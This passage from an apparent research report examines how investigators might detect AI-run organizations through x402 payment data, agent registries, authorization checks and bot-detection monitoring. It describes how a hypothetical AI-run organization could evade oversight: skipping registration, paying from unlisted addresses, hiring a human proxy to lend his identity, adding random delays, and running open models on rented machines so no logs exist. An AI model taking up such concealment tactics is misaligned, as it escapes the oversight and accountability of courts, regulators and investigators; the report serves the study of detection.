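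Different periods and filters explain some of the gaps, but the biggest ones come from different definitions of an x402 payment. Ling and colleagues applied several rules to the same 280 days. Counting every USDC transfer sent by any address that had ever relayed a signed authorization gave $42.3 billion. Counting all signed authorizations gave $772 million, and restricting those to known facilitators gave $44.1 million. Bitquery used a broad rule of this kind to reach $2.59 billion, but 88% of that went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains, which Bitquery itself says has nothing to do with agents.

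Anyone using these figures to estimate how many AI-run organizations exist should probably check which of the nine rows a headline figure for "AI agent payments" came from. Even the filtered rows exclude only payments that look artificial, so they still include payments made by people and scripts.

### Voluntary registries of AI agents

If the payments don't reveal an AI, perhaps the agents could identify themselves. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard that went live in January 2026, provides a public registry for this. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* When the owner sends a transaction, a smart contract issues a numbered token for the agent. The token points to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can also name a payment wallet, but must provide a signature from that wallet to prove consent. A second contract collects customer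 reviews, and a third, meant for independent checks of agents' work, had not launched when the study ended in May.

None of this establishes that there is an AI, since a person could register a script or nothing at all. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents. Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 registrations across 26 blockchains by August, but that total reflects the low cost of registering more than the number of agents at work.

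The reviews are no better as evidence. Submitting one typically costs less than six cents, and reviewers don't need to have bought anything. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left. These problems also weaken TRM's strict test, because a registration can help a payer pass it.

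An organization that didn't want to cooperate would not register, or it could register one harmless agent and pay for everything else from a different address. Since most agents that use x402 apparently haven't registered, a missing entry isn't suspicious. The registry is more likely to expose an organization that needs customers and registers to attract them. If the organization lists its real payment wallet, it links the agent's description to every payment that wallet has made.

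### Checking whom an agent represents

Payment companies are working on a different remedy that requires the agent to show who authorized it. Google's AP2 protocol lets a seller verify that a user approved an agent's purchases, and Visa has a Trusted Agent Protocol for card payments. Proof's x401 protocol goes further by including a government ID check. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that when an institution's agent pays, the record should include evidence of the agent's mandate, its budget, the other party and the policy it was following.

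Such records would be very useful after something goes wrong. Visa lists four parties that might be held responsible for an agent's mistake: the person who gave it the task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model, and the merchant. With a signed mandate, a court could at least start with the person who signed it.

The checks work only where sellers insist on them. An organization that couldn't pass could buy elsewhere, or pay someone like Bob, the contractor who agreed to sign its lease, to lend his identity. Investigators would then have Bob's name, which is a good lead, but they wouldn't learn from the check that Bob does whatever the software asks. The organization might also log in to an ordinary customer account in Bob's name without mentioning an agent.

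In principle, the protected processors that can seal an agent's key could also provide stronger proof that a particular AI signed a payment. But only someone who wanted to prove this would use them that way.

### Looking for machine-like behavior

Monitoring is the one remedy that doesn't need the organization's help, and it is quite good at finding automation. For *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025), researchers labeled 200 Solana accounts by hand as human or bot, then trained a model on features such as the time between transactions. The model classified about 2.2 million accounts. The researchers checked 194 of them and found six mistakes, an accuracy of about 97%. Three of the misclassified accounts belonged to people who traded very fast, and three were slow, steady bots.

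The model had no category for AI, and it isn't clear that the same data could support one. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) groups the addresses of known bots by how often they trade, how much, what fees they pay, how often they succeed and how many different tokens they use. These features can distinguish trading styles, but a language model and a fixed program can trade in the same style.

Even a test for AI that was 97% accurate would be wrong about most of the addresses it flagged if AI-run organizations were rare. Suppose 1,000 addresses out of a million belong to such organizations. The test would correctly flag 970 of them, but it would also flag 3% of the other 999,000, or 29,970. Only about 3% of the flagged addresses would belong to AI-run organizations.

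Ling and colleagues measured how evenly each frequent payer's activity was spread over the day, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The typical payer in the fictitious tier scored 0.08, while the typical customer of an advertised service scored 0.79. Real customers seem to follow roughly human hours, perhaps because people give their agents work during the day. An AI-run organization that buys data all night would look more like a wash-trading script than a real customer.

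Websites can collect much more information about their visitors than a blockchain records. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary (2026) tested detectors on visitors using a web browser. Most detectors classify visitors only as humans or bots, and two misclassified 39.1% and 34.5% of AI agents as human. When Choudhary added AI agents as a third category, the detectors identified them perfectly in all 30 runs of the controlled benchmark. Choudhary also tried to fool the detectors with artificial cursor movements and recordings of real ones, and reports that two features still reliably distinguished the agents.

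A website operator using such a detector might well notice an agent shopping under Bob's name. The detector would be little help with x402, where the buyer's software contacts the server directly and there is no cursor to track. The operator also can't tell whether the agent is running an organization or shopping for a person.

The warehouse organization would be particularly hard to spot from its payments. It pays its contractors every Friday and Bob's LLC once a month, much as any small firm with payroll software does. To look less mechanical, it could add random delays or have Bob send the money. Its regular purchases of AI model access are a clue, but a weak one because so many human-run businesses now buy it too.

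The company that sells the organization access to a model is in a much better position to tell. If it keeps logs, they may contain the software's requests for decisions about which contractor to hire and what to pay her, and a court could order the company to produce them. If the organization ran an open model on rented machines, no model seller would have such logs. Investigators would have to find the machines and examine what was running on them before anyone switched them off.
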